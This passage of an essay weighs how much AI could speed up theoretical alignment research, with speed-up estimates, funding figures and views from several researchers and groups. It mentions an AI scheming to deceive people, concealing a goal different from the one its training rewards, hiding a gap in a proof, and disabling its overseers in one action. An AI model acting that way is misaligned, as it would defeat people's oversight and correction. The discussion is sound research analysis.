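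One commenter replied that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems today whose solutions would help much with AGI. The commenter argued that in most sciences, turning a question into precise mathematics is most of the work, and nobody knows a systematic way to do it. Another wrote that alignment needs better conceptual insight more than it needs proof-based guarantees. The essay's author largely agreed about insight but thought the obstacle varied by problem. The problem of breaking a neural network into understandable circuits seems fairly close to being stated precisely, while the question of whether different minds would converge on the same moral views seems very far from it.

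AI has helped most where the question was already clear. Kosoy and Pathak had posed their bandit problem and written notes on it before GPT-6 Astra improved their bound. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, describe the same division of labour in the theory of machine learning, where AI tools turn a researcher's rough sketch of a proof into a rigorous one. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which is closer to agent foundations, studies how someone can get stuck in a bad equilibrium with their own future selves. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI.

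Wentworth and Lorell have had less success. According to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, Lorell tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average. The models were most useful as a better search engine, finding known facts relevant to the pair's work. They often wrote useful code and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel, they were "almost always useless" and produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When another reader asked about Fable and Sol, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the reply was that both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too soon to tell whether they could help with novel theory. Both companies have released stronger models since.

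Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, doubts that AI has produced any conceptually novel mathematics. He sees no equivalent of "move 37", the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. He expects more computing power to produce such ideas eventually, but perhaps only in the sense that a random proof generator would eventually prove everything provable. The Riemann proof makes this doubt harder to sustain, because Claude contributed a crucial idea to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The proof doesn't show, however, that AI can decide which problem to pose.

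### Real progress and plausible nonsense

If time is short, Wentworth and Lorell expect to hand some research to AI. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, they warn that people will still have to distinguish "slop from actual progress". A theory of agency could be well written and internally consistent but still describe the wrong thing.

Formal verification solves part of this problem. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* argues that the theoretical alignment community should insist on it, and should prepare for a period when skill at posing questions is scarcer than skill at answering them. A proof checker would catch an AI that hid a gap in a long argument, but not one that proved a theorem about a definition of "corrigible" that left out something important.

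The Riemann proof also shows that people can have a proof and still be far from understanding it. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

How much of the theory people need to understand depends on its purpose. Kosoy wants theorems that work like security proofs in cryptography. An unreadable proof could do this, as long as people understood the protocol, the assumptions and the definition of security. Wentworth wants people to look inside a trained AI and recognise its concepts, so he needs an explanation that a person can follow.

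AI companies may also automate other research first. *Will we get automated alignment research* includes an argument that AI will speed up capabilities research before safety research, mainly because capabilities research has clearer measures of success. When Anthropic studied AI agents as alignment researchers, it gave them the measurable task of training models to be less prone to deception, flattery and other common failures, many of which already have public benchmarks. Anthropic contrasts these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Defining an agent correctly is closer to the hard-to-supervise problems, because no benchmark would show that a definition was right.

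### How much faster could the work go?

Soares's guess of a century for three to six people amounts to 300 to 600 researcher-years. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and does not speed up the rest, the work would take 100 × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) years instead of 100. For example, if AI makes 60% of the work 20 times faster, that part shrinks from 60 years to 3, the other 40 years are unchanged, and the total is 43 years.

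| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Years if 5 times faster | Years if 20 times faster | Years if instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76 | 71.5 | 70 |
| 60% | 52 | 43 | 40 |
| 90% | 28 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 20.8 | 6 | 1 |

Once AI is 20 times faster than people, the share of the work it can do matters far more than further increases in speed. Doing its 60% of the work instantly would save only another 3 years, while raising its share to 90% would save 28.5 years. To finish within 10 years at 20 times the speed, AI would have to take over about 95% of the work. Even if it took over everything, the work would still last 5 years, which is longer than the 3 years in Christiano's warning.

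More researchers would help with the work that AI doesn't speed up. Fifty people working in perfect parallel would need about 6 to 12 years without AI, or about 2.6 to 5.2 years if AI made 60% of the work 20 times faster.

But the search for definitions may be harder to divide among researchers, because each idea may depend on the one before. Suppose half of the 40 years of work that AI doesn't speed up has to be done in sequence, at the pace of the original small group. Fifty people would then need 21 to 23 years, and 500 would still need slightly more than 20.

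The most important assumption is therefore how much of the work people have to do themselves, in sequence. The evidence is mixed. Church and Turing looked for a definition of computation separately and at the same time, and Turing found a more convincing one. Wentworth and Lorell study abstraction through both physical systems and trained networks, and they think progress on either would make the other much easier. Separate teams could work on each, but this also suggests that some steps will be much slower until others are complete.

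Soares's figure of a century is a guess that nobody can check. If the right figure were 50 years, every time in these calculations would halve. The fully sequential work in the last example would then take 10 years, which is still too long for the shorter forecasts for transformative AI.

AI may also become useful to theorists only shortly before it becomes dangerous. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* compares its forecast for mathematics with those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose median dates are June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If these forecasts are right, theorists would have very strong mathematical help from AI for about 21 months before AI could do AI research better than people. In that time, a group that needed 43 years to finish the work would complete 4% of it. Fifty people would complete between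 a third and two thirds, but only if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

### A pause, more money, or more help from AI

A pause would postpone the deadline, and theorists could keep using existing AI systems, but it would not by itself produce a theory. In ten years, the 13 to 15 people in the small groups would put in 130 to 150 researcher-years, at most half of Soares's lower figure. If AI made 60% of the work 20 times faster, that figure would fall to 129 researcher-years, slightly less than the groups would put in. This is why Kosoy can support a pause and still think that theory is the most important thing to do with the time.

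More funding would increase the number of researchers. At CORAL's rate of about $200,000 a year for each researcher, fifty would cost about $10 million a year, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* includes an AI-generated estimate of $105 million to $145 million for total investment in a few organisations that work on formal verification and related tools. The essay predicts much more philanthropic money soon, and describes skilled people and capable institutions as scarcer than capital.

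That may be true of the field as a whole, but CORAL asked for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. When asked how the project might fail, Kosoy listed not finding a suitable person, hiring someone who wasn't skilled enough, and choosing an unsuccessful research direction. Money would not remove any of these risks, and new researchers need training, so funding would help most if it came several years before the deadline.

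Handing most of the work to AI is the only option that could compress Soares's century into a few years without a much larger field. It is also the riskiest, because the optimistic case assumes that the AI isn't scheming, meaning deceiving people to pursue its own goals. Confirming this for an AI capable of inventing a theory of agency would require solving part of the problem the theory is for. It would be safer for people to choose the definitions and assumptions and have AI explore their consequences, but the human work would still limit the speed-up.

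### Aiming for less than a complete theory

Researchers could also aim for results that would help engineers before anyone has a general theory of agents. AISI hopes that learning theory will supply warning signs of failure, proofs that some methods cannot work, and better algorithms. One of its open problems is to put an upper limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Another is to find a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal different from the one its training rewards.

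The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has already narrowed its aims in this way. It had been looking for a general way to assess heuristic arguments about neural networks, and it now wants to understand a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. An ARC researcher reported in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the group was making its fastest theoretical progress since at least 2022, mostly because it had adopted this more specific goal.

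Random testing works badly for rare behaviour. Estimating a behaviour's frequency to within about 10% requires seeing it roughly 100 times. If a network does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, that takes about 100 billion runs. A method that could estimate the rate from the network's structure would be valuable to developers now, and they could check it against reliable estimates from sampling on more common behaviour.

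One reader of *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* said that theory had hardly affected deep learning in twenty years, except for muP, a method from Tensor Programs that lets engineers tune training settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Another commenter answered that safety depends on theory more than capability does, because developers can improve capability by trial and error, while a safety method may have to work every time. A third warned that some of the same theory could make AI more capable. A full understanding of singular learning theory, for example, might lead to better training algorithms.

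Yudkowsky objects that the properties people can prove are the wrong ones. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that no number of proofs limiting the rounding errors in a network's calculations would make a difference, because rounding errors were never going to kill anyone. He argued that even if an AI stored its knowledge in a tidier form than today's networks do, its concepts would be unlabelled and would not exactly match human concepts or reality. A theorem about what the AI optimises inside its own model would then not guarantee safety in the real world.

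This is a strong objection to treating any available proof as progress, but it applies less to some partial theories. Unlike a bound on rounding errors, an estimate of how often a model will deceive its users concerns behaviour that people care about. Natural latents directly address the gap between human and machine concepts, although Wentworth and Lorell have not closed it.

The guarantees may also be too weak. AISI notes that some methods for supervising AI would ensure honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, and that a single error could be catastrophic in some settings. If an AI took ten million actions a day and one in a million was dishonest, it would act dishonestly ten times a day. That might be tolerable if people could find and reverse the AI's mistakes, but not if the AI could disable its overseers with a single action.

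Partial theory is therefore best suited to systems that people can still correct. If it helped keep the first transformative systems under control, a complete theory would not be needed until someone built an AI that people could no longer correct.
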